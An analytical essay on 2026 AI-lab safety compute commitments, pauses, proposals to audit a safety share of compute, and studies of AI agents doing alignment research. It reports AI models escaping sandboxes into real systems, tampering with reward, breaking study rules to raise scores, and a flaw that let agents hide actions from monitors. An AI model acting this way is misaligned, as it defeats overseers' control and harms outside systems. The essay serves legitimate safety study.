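In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. The research they wanted went well beyond alignment and included tests for dangerous abilities and defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. They argued that without this research, developers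 would have to risk building unsafe systems or fall behind less careful rivals.

Giving safety a third of a research budget differs from giving it a third of a company's compute, because research budgets include salaries and much of the compute serves customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. If research spending is proportional to research compute, safety gets about 9% of this company's research budget. Raising that share to a third would take about 18% of the company's total compute, fairly close to the popular reading of OpenAI's pledge.

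Gan's 5% is a modeling assumption, not a figure from any company's accounts. He cites accounts from one frontier lab in 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, but this figure doesn't show how much went to safety. He also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. That list doesn't include safety separately, and a company that can move chips so freely could also take them back from safety teams after a promise had served its purpose.

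In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring systems use compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute they monitor. This figure is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge. If monitored inference took up a tenth of a company's compute, monitoring would add only 2% of the total. Monitoring also catches bad behavior in present systems, while the pledge was for research on aligning much stronger ones. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it was investing aggressively in alignment research, but gave no percentage for it.

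### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first issued in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Such a pause would have been close to Plan C.

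Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead." The company now publishes Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps in place of the old thresholds. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that the company blamed a "collective action problem" created by competition and the US government's dislike of regulation.

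The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the change closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The second view goes too far, because for more than two years the old policy publicly committed the company to specific conditions, and Anthropic announced the change openly. But the company could remove the promise whenever keeping it seemed too burdensome. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April 2 and July 8.

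Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a company with a lead of only a few weeks. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators. If they believe this, their companies will not carry out Plan C unless one of them gets much further ahead. But in the following months, Anthropic slowed some of its work without a regulator telling it to.

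### What the companies held back in 2026

The slowdown at Anthropic began in spring, before the year's most public incidents. In early April, its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic had concluded that its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its monitoring had not kept up with its own use of AI agents.

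According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), roughly 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Every team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

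Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring used to train a model through rewards, for about a month in April. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn rewards by cheating. In some training runs, it had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach the model to hide what it was thinking. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

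A later experiment suggests that the freeze was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same simulations, and none misbehaved as badly. The freeze is a small example of what the plan is meant to achieve, because Anthropic held up part of its training pipeline to deal with a cause of misalignment. But the freeze applied only to changes to the environments, and Anthropic did not say that training itself had stopped.

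In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, when OpenAI described these steps.

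Anthropic at first took a different public position, saying a few days before OpenAI's announcement that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On August 31 it disclosed that it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, because its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

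OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

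By November 18, OpenAI was also holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) cites it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI acknowledges there that its new requirements, which include stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, slow down releases.

### Where the staff and compute went

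Alex Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described OpenAI's August measures as a shift of resources toward safety. That is fair, but most of the effort the companies described went into containment, monitoring and security, which come before the main pause under Plan C. Neither company has reported using a large share of its chips for alignment research over a long period.

When OpenAI moved projects into more secure environments, it put safety and alignment work first, so those researchers could restart while many others waited. Restarting earlier did not necessarily mean getting more chips, and when use of Astra-class models fell in August, other models took up most of the capacity.

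In Gan's model, resources for safety can come from customers or from capability research, and the companies used both sources in 2026. Taking them from customers leaves capability research on schedule, while taking them from capability research slows the frontier and gives safety work more time to catch up. Anthropic's customers went without new features because the 150 engineers worked on safety instead. The pauses in reinforcement learning took time from capability research, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its frontier work.

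Senior safety staff were leaving OpenAI in the same period. The recent departures listed by Axios include Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, employees have some power to make a company slow down, at least while it still needs them for research. That power would shrink as AI took over their jobs, which is when the plan calls for the switch to safety work.

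The episodes of 2026 are better evidence of willingness than the 2023 pledge, because both companies accepted real delays while preparing for expected stock market listings. But the delays were short. A complete two-week stop would use up half of a one-month lead, and these stops were only partial. The leader's closest rival was also slowing down in the same weeks, so the leader lost even less ground. Plan C requires a delay of two to nine months, possibly while rivals continue at full speed.

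It is also easier to decide when to end a security pause. Anthropic's engineers could return to their products once their teams had met the criteria, and OpenAI could resume training after fixing the flaws its agents had found. A company that paused to find out whether its AI systems were trustworthy would have no comparable list of repairs. Freedman told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company. Market pressure would grow every month during a long pause, and managers who wanted to continue it might have no clear result to show.

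## How to define and check a safety share of compute

A company's promise to devote a quarter of its compute to safety means little unless it specifies a quarter of what, over what period, and who decides which work counts. OpenAI's 2023 pledge left most of these terms undefined. In 2026, several groups drafted rules that outsiders could check. All of them faced the difficulty that much safety research also makes AI more capable.

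### What the promise has to specify

A safety share has to apply to whatever compute the company has at the time, or it will shrink as the company grows. That total should include rented chips and work that outside firms do for the company. Otherwise the company could give its own chips to the safety team and buy capability work elsewhere. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) list the use of outside compute among the evasions that worry them most. Larsen also co-wrote the Plan C roadmap.

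The averaging period matters because a long one lets a company put the work off. A company could meet a yearly average of 25% by using no compute for safety for nine months, then using all of it for safety for three. A safety window of two to nine months could end before the safety work began. Dean and Larsen suggest a public disclosure every two weeks.

The commitment also has to cover running models, not only training them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that pretraining took up 90–99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely heavily on other methods, such as distillation and training on data that other models generate. Automated researchers run on inference, so a rule that counted only training compute would miss their work, whether on safety or capabilities.

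Chips differ in quality. Suppose a company has 75 new chips and 25 old ones, and a new chip does three times the work of an old one. A safety team that gets all the old chips has 25% of the chips but 10% of the compute. Dean and Larsen would convert all chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and have companies publish the conversion rates. These rates are approximate because how much work a chip does also depends on the software and networking around it.

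The company knows its projects best, but it also has the most to gain from counting too many of them as safety work, so an outsider has to be able to examine how it classifies them.

### The AI Futures Project: publish the safety work

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" (deliberately control the speed of) automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation. The proposal closest to a safety share would require a company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability work. The company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

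A regulator probably couldn't tell safety research from capability research, because the company knows more than the regulator and most projects mix the two. One proposed solution is to make the company publish the results and code from its safety compute. If it used that compute for capability research, it would pay for all of the compute but share the benefits with its competitors. An inspector would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

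The safety minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies could withhold some code with prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors, who would see the full records, would make sure any capability progress was disclosed. Once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to around 25%.

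Serving customers also creates a loophole, because a company could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying outside AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check that customers were really using the compute, although interviews with protected whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough.

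A little algebra shows how much depends on the safety label. Let C be the share of compute in capability work, S the safety share, and e the capability progress from a unit of safety compute relative to a unit of capability compute. Then

effective capability share = C + eS.

The paper assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability work would, so the spillover rate e is 0.2 and the effective capability share is 5% + 5% = 10%. If e were 0.5, the share would be 17.5%. If all the safety research were mislabeled capability work, the share would be 30%, because customers would still be using the other 70%. The customer minimum therefore accounts for most of the slowdown. Mislabeling would reduce the amount of safety research more than it would weaken the slowdown.

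The authors admit that publication could make the research less useful, because a company that doesn't want to reveal its production code may run its safety experiments on something less realistic. Publication would also reduce the lead, since rivals would get any capability gains without doing the research. They acknowledge that exposing algorithmic secrets suits an international deal better than action by the US alone, which is partly why they limit the requirement to safety research.

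A constant percentage also gains most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, but the authors most want time later, when the danger is greater and AI labor is worth more. They suggest two other approaches that handle this better, one of which would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Without exemptions, this would deprive safety researchers of the best AI labor, which Plan C depends on. The authors would like to exempt safety research but worry that companies would game the exemption, so they raise the option of allowing AI-assisted safety research only within the published share. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a limit on capability compute as about as good as such a delay, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both.

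The AI Futures Project thinks the best approach in principle is to limit risk, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company could then choose any method that reduced the danger. But the estimates would be subjective, and companies would press the assessors for favorable ones. The project also concedes that such a limit may not give companies enough reason to do long-term alignment research, which a safety share would at least provide compute for.

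### Limiting capability work instead

A regulator can also define capability work, restrict it, and leave the rest to the company. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for such a definition. Cutting the compute used for the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially. This should remain true when companies adjust or rename their projects to avoid the restriction. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

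The simplest definition that meets all three requirements counts everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because they want companies to be free to use their remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development." In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than exempt real capability work. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible.

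They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to match what actually improves capabilities. If their definition proved hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, product development or both. Dropping the safety exemption would make the rule easier to enforce, but compute spent on alignment would then count against the same limit as capability research, and a company under competitive pressure would have good reason to cut alignment first.

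Dean and Larsen's proposal, published the same day, describes an accounting system for a limit of this kind. A company would record every job on its chips: who started it, which chips and data it used and, for jobs that run a model, which model it was and whether the output feeds into training. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. An outside auditor would check the result, and the company would publish it with an estimated error rate. The company would also publish descriptions of, say, 30 non-capability projects drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

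They illustrate the effect with invented figures for one company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability work's share falls by 46 points. Customers get 32 of those points, and the research category that would include alignment gets only seven. Limiting capability work therefore doesn't guarantee that safety research gets the freed compute. The table lists monitoring separately, which is useful because a company could otherwise meet much of a safety share by monitoring its existing products.

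A limit on capability research's share of compute also lets the absolute amount grow. If this company's total compute grew to 3.3 times its original size, the 20% would supply as much capability research as the 66% did before. That would take about 13 months if compute tripled every year, as in the earlier illustration of OpenAI's pledge. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by a year. Larsen and Dean think this most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up more durable measures.

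They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. They argue that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic accounting, though further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% limit could use 21%, two-fifths more than allowed.

### The Institute for Progress: thresholds first

In a report, the Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, is more doubtful that a slowdown is necessary. It finds good evidence that companies are automating AI research, but far less evidence of how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. Its plan would take effect only if automation passed a threshold. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed the threshold, the government would give it incentives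 to move compute and staff out of those activities.

A company could use the resources to deploy existing AI more widely, by serving customers and building new applications. It could also use them to make further automation safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient, for example with better defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The plan sets no minimum for either use, so a company could devote everything to serving customers and nothing to alignment. That would still slow the risky work, but the company would use up its lead without learning whether its systems were trustworthy.

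The report leaves central questions open, including which activities the plan should cover, how best to use the freed resources, and how long policymakers would have to decide. It does offer tests for choosing policies. A policy should target only serious and irreversible harms, interfere as little as possible with the use of existing AI, and be worth having even if the risks prove small. It also shouldn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. A voluntary safety share would put cautious companies at a disadvantage, because only they would adopt it.

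Fist, Khan and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to develop verification technology with industry. Their recommendations include hardware for testing the technology, prize competitions, and a data center whose computations outsiders could fully verify. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of their report, they write that their approach would be impossible without such preparation. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, especially if the government regulates badly.

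### Four projects near the line

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard example of safety research that helped capabilities. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This makes the first model better at following instructions, and therefore more useful. Dean and Larsen would count RLHF as capability work. Under the AI Futures rule it would count as safety as long as the company published it. But researchers published RLHF in 2017, and the whole industry went on to use it. Publication removes a company's private advantage but doesn't prevent the capability gain, and in 2017 few auditors could have known how large that gain would be.

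Better oversight of agents helps capability research less directly. A monitor that reliably catches an agent cheating makes it safer to leave the agent working alone, so the company can run more agents on capability research. Research on the monitor seems a fair use of a safety share, but the compute used to run it all day watching capability agents is closer to part of capability research. Dean and Larsen's records would link each monitoring job to the job it watches, so an auditor could count the monitoring compute toward whichever side required it.

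When a company labels an interpretability project, which studies what happens inside a model, it may not yet know the result. Suppose researchers looking for signs of deception find that part of a network does almost nothing, and that removing it cuts the compute needed to run the model by 10%. If the company uses 60% of its compute for inference, this frees 6% of the total, which is more than the AI Futures Project's starting minimum for safety. An auditor who classified the project only at the start would miss this gain. The AI Futures Project suggests an alternative to publication that handles this case better. Auditors would estimate how much the company would gain by using a project's capability insights in its best models, and the government would adjust the safety minimum to allow for those gains.

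Training a model to be a better safety researcher is the hardest case, because Plan C depends on it and, as Leike conceded, such a model would probably be good at capability research too. Dean and Larsen's definition includes training more capable AI, so this training would use up part of the 15%. Under the AI Futures rule, the company might have to publish its training methods, which would show every rival how to train a better AI researcher. A compromise would be to count the training as safety only if the company used the finished model solely for safety research. Job records could show where the model ran, but not whether the capability team had reused the training tasks. Until someone can check that, it is safer to count the training as capability work and set the limit high enough to leave room for it.

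### Whether alignment research speeds up AI progress

These cases support the broader objection that a large safety share might bring transformative AI closer. The post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* argues that practical alignment methods make current systems useful, as RLHF did, and will be needed to build automated researchers. Research is hard to evaluate, so an AI system can produce work that looks good but isn't. Solving that problem would give a developer an automated researcher that can speed up everything else. If the developer fails, the author expects it to catch the early systems cheating and find them useless. The author would welcome a long period of such failure because it would give society more time to prepare.

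One answer is that a safety share has to be compared with what the chips would otherwise do. In the formula above, moving compute from capability work to safety slows capabilities as long as e is below 1. AI Futures assumes e is 0.2. But e could exceed 1 if untrustworthy output is the main thing holding back automated research, because a few alignment results could then advance capabilities more than spending the same compute on capability work.

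Another answer, in Carlsmith's terms, is that faster capability progress does no harm if the safety range widens even faster. The Institute for Progress similarly expects safety work to help make rapid progress sustainable. This answer holds only if the alignment methods keep working on stronger systems. A method that only makes today's products more obedient could advance the capability frontier without widening the safety range.

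The post's author responds by favoring research that would help most with later systems, above all benchmarks for alignment. Automated researchers could then work to improve alignment scores as they do capability scores. The author concedes that such benchmarks might also speed up current systems, and that they would have to withstand AI systems searching for ways to cheat. Aligning a system at one level of capability might require help from a system one level higher, which humans would have to supervise.

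The objection is a good reason not to count on a safety share to slow AI development, but a weaker reason to withhold compute from alignment, because it depends on early automated researchers being easy to catch if they sabotage their work. The roadmap for Plan C treats hidden sabotage by such systems as one of the main dangers.

### Finding a relabeled project

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how much AI research AI systems do and how this affects safety and oversight. Companies would record how they divide their compute, how many researchers they employ, how researchers spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes to capital such as chips rather than to people. They would also track how often AI systems try to subvert the research and which important decisions involve AI. Tests and staff surveys would show whether AI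 speeds up safety research as much as capability research. Chan and colleagues worry that it won't, because progress in safety is harder to measure. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures, including the division of compute, in confidence.

Suppose a company has a project that trains agents on harder programming tasks. It renames the project "agent reliability" and moves it into the safety share. The compute figures will show capability work falling and safety work rising, just as they would if the company had kept its promise. Headcount and time records may reveal the relabeling, because they will show the same people doing the same tasks under a new heading, unless the company relabels those records too. The capital share would hardly change, because it measures automation.

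Job records are better evidence because they can show that the output of an "agent reliability" job went into the next general model. Random samples also help. If relabeled projects use 10% of the compute reported as non-capability research, 30 independent draws weighted by compute have a 96% chance of including at least one. If they use 2%, the chance is 45% for one disclosure and about 97% over six disclosures, or three months, with 30 new draws each time. Someone still has to recognize a relabeled project when it is drawn, and the company writes the project descriptions, so auditors would need to see the underlying code and data.

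The speed of capability progress offers a separate check. If a company reports cutting its capability compute by two-thirds but its internal models keep improving just as fast, the company should have to explain why. METR tried to measure this speed at Anthropic, and *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, quotes its finding that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. With a range that wide, an auditor could detect a large deception but not a modest one. Skeptics of the finding pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute had been growing even faster than its models' capabilities, so an auditor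 would also need to know the absolute amount of compute behind the progress.

Such an auditor needs access to the company, and by November 2026 outside assessors had some. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine internal models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. The assignments OpenAI described concern alignment and safeguards, and none is an audit of its compute. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* objects that the access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused. This would seriously limit an audit of compute, because the engineers on a relabeled project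 would know its real purpose even if the records didn't show it.

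## What AI systems have done so far as alignment researchers

Even if auditors can confirm that a company has moved its chips to safety research, the plan still needs AI systems that can use them to do worthwhile alignment work. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. By autumn 2026, researchers at Anthropic, Princeton, Meta and elsewhere had tested how much of a researcher's job AI agents could do. The agents did very well on tasks a computer could score, but poorly when they had to judge the quality of their own work.

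### The stages of a research project

A research project involves choosing a question, proposing a method, running the experiment and interpreting the result. Suppose a researcher worries that a chatbot flatters its users and decides to study whether training can stop it from agreeing with false statements. She collects a few hundred such statements as a test, thinks of a training method, writes the code and trains the model. If the chatbot agrees with fewer false statements afterward, she has to work out whether it has become more honest or has just learned to disagree with every statement.

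Choosing a research question includes deciding how to measure success, which can be as hard as finding a method. An agent that can only propose methods and run experiments is still useful, but people have to supply the tests and interpret the results.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which people chose the question and AI agents did most of the remaining work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had the agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team studied in its December 2023 paper.

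The problem is a simplified version of one that people will face later, when they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model stands in for the human, and a larger model stands in for the smarter AI. The small model, or weak teacher, labels a set of training examples and gets some of them wrong. The larger model, or strong student, learns from those labels. A student that only copies its teacher will be no better than the teacher. Researchers want a training method that draws on the student's existing capabilities, so that it becomes more accurate than the flawed labels it learned from.

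They measure success by the "performance gap recovered," or PGR. Let W be the weak teacher's accuracy, C the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels, and P the accuracy it reaches with the method under test. Then

PGR = (P − W) / (C − W).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the student does as well as one trained on correct labels.

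The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own sandbox. They could train models, send predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR score, post findings on a shared forum and copy one another's code. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents came up with the specific ideas, tested them, analyzed the results and decided what to try next.

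Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, and computing and model use cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The difference is impressive, but the humans were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the two authors worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the task, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods against the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend trying such methods on entirely new data.

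Some of the agents' ideas were unusual. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to mark the better reply, then favored training examples on which this pattern agreed with the teacher. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the examples whose labels best matched the way the student already grouped similar texts. Wen and colleagues call the second method "alien," but they could still follow it. They report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing solutions would have.

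The vague starting points made a large difference. Without them, the nine agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human one. In development runs, agents did worse with more detailed instructions, whether they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or pick from a long list of ready-made ideas. Agents that could organize their own work tended to run a small experiment first and start a long training run only if the idea held up.

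### Other tasks and production training

The researchers next applied two of the best methods to judging math answers and computer code. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, gives PGRs of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code for the best method. The code result was still about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, and these were much less accurate for code.

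The researchers had less success when they used Anthropic's production training system to apply one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4. The method uses the student's preference between two replies to estimate how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. On production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they only asked the model for a one-letter choice between A and B.

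Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical post gives its earlier score as 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The failure therefore doesn't rule out that the best method would work in production, but nobody has shown that it does. Wen and colleagues found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. Anthropic also says it deliberately chose a problem whose single objective score makes it unusually well suited to automation.

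### Training out ten known faults

In August 2026, Anthropic published a second study, with a task closer to the ordinary work of a safety team. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a model with a known fault and had them train the fault out. The study covered ten faults in small open models of two to seven billion parameters.

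For each fault, four agents first wrote a shared survey of published research. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, picked a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how it performed. AI monitors checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules, which banned copying a stronger model's answers or training on test material. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

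The score measures how much a method closes the gap between the original model and a perfect result. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the combined score is zero.

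The table shows the results from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The human column counts only ideas that passed a check for damage to the model's general abilities.

| Fault | Best agent method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a stated goal) | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing) | 79% | 2% |
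| Jailbreaks (giving in to prompts that disguise a harmful request) | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | None submitted |
| Power seeking | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | 40% | None submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | None submitted |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) | 26% | 12% |

The researchers kept one benchmark for each fault hidden to find out whether the agents had fixed the fault or only learned the tests. Some hidden benchmarks were close to the ones the agents had used. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of other text-adventure games from the same collection. The prompt injection test was more demanding because it moved from text tasks to an agent using tools. For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked toward only one benchmark instead of several,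 the improvement did not generalize.

The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to another to provoke bad behavior. For each fault, they chose the leading method that scored best on the hidden benchmark. Models trained with these methods behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison. The same methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, up to 14 billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, teams of 12 agents reduced all ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, though these agents were optimizing the Petri scores directly.

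The improvements came with some loss of general ability. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that fixing each of the ten faults made the models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. The methods still passed the check for such losses because it used too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The method that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking also lowered the model's score on a test of grade-school math by 10 points.

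Chen and colleagues also tried agents on a much more capable model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly stronger than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the failed trial on Sonnet 4, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent was optimizing the Petri audit used to measure the 65%, while the released model's training had many other aims. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive the further reinforcement learning that commercial models go through.

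In both Anthropic studies, agents sometimes broke the rules to raise their scores, and the researchers excluded the cases they found.

### Why the human comparison is uneven

The human ideas in the August study came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The research team then implemented it and trained the model. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

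Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans got only one attempt. They couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tested roughly 150 methods for a typical fault. The best of 150 noisy scores is also probably partly due to luck. The scoring rules made a single attempt riskier, since an idea got zero if it failed to improve one benchmark or did too much damage to general ability. One human idea closed 68% of the gap on deception but failed the ability check, and its author might have been able to repair it after seeing the result. The 28 humans also may not have included the strongest alignment researchers, who often work at the leading companies.

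The study's evidence for agents is stronger on cost. Each agent used about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents would cost about $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips, and a person would cost $1,200 for eight hours. For a similar amount, a company can get either one untested idea from a person or scores for well over a hundred methods tried by agents.

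The researchers also compared 30 runs that began with one of the submitted human ideas with 30 that didn't, and the two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues point out that all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach published in 2023. When the researchers removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although they tried this only once. The agents mostly adapted and tuned published methods, which is also a large part of what human researchers do.

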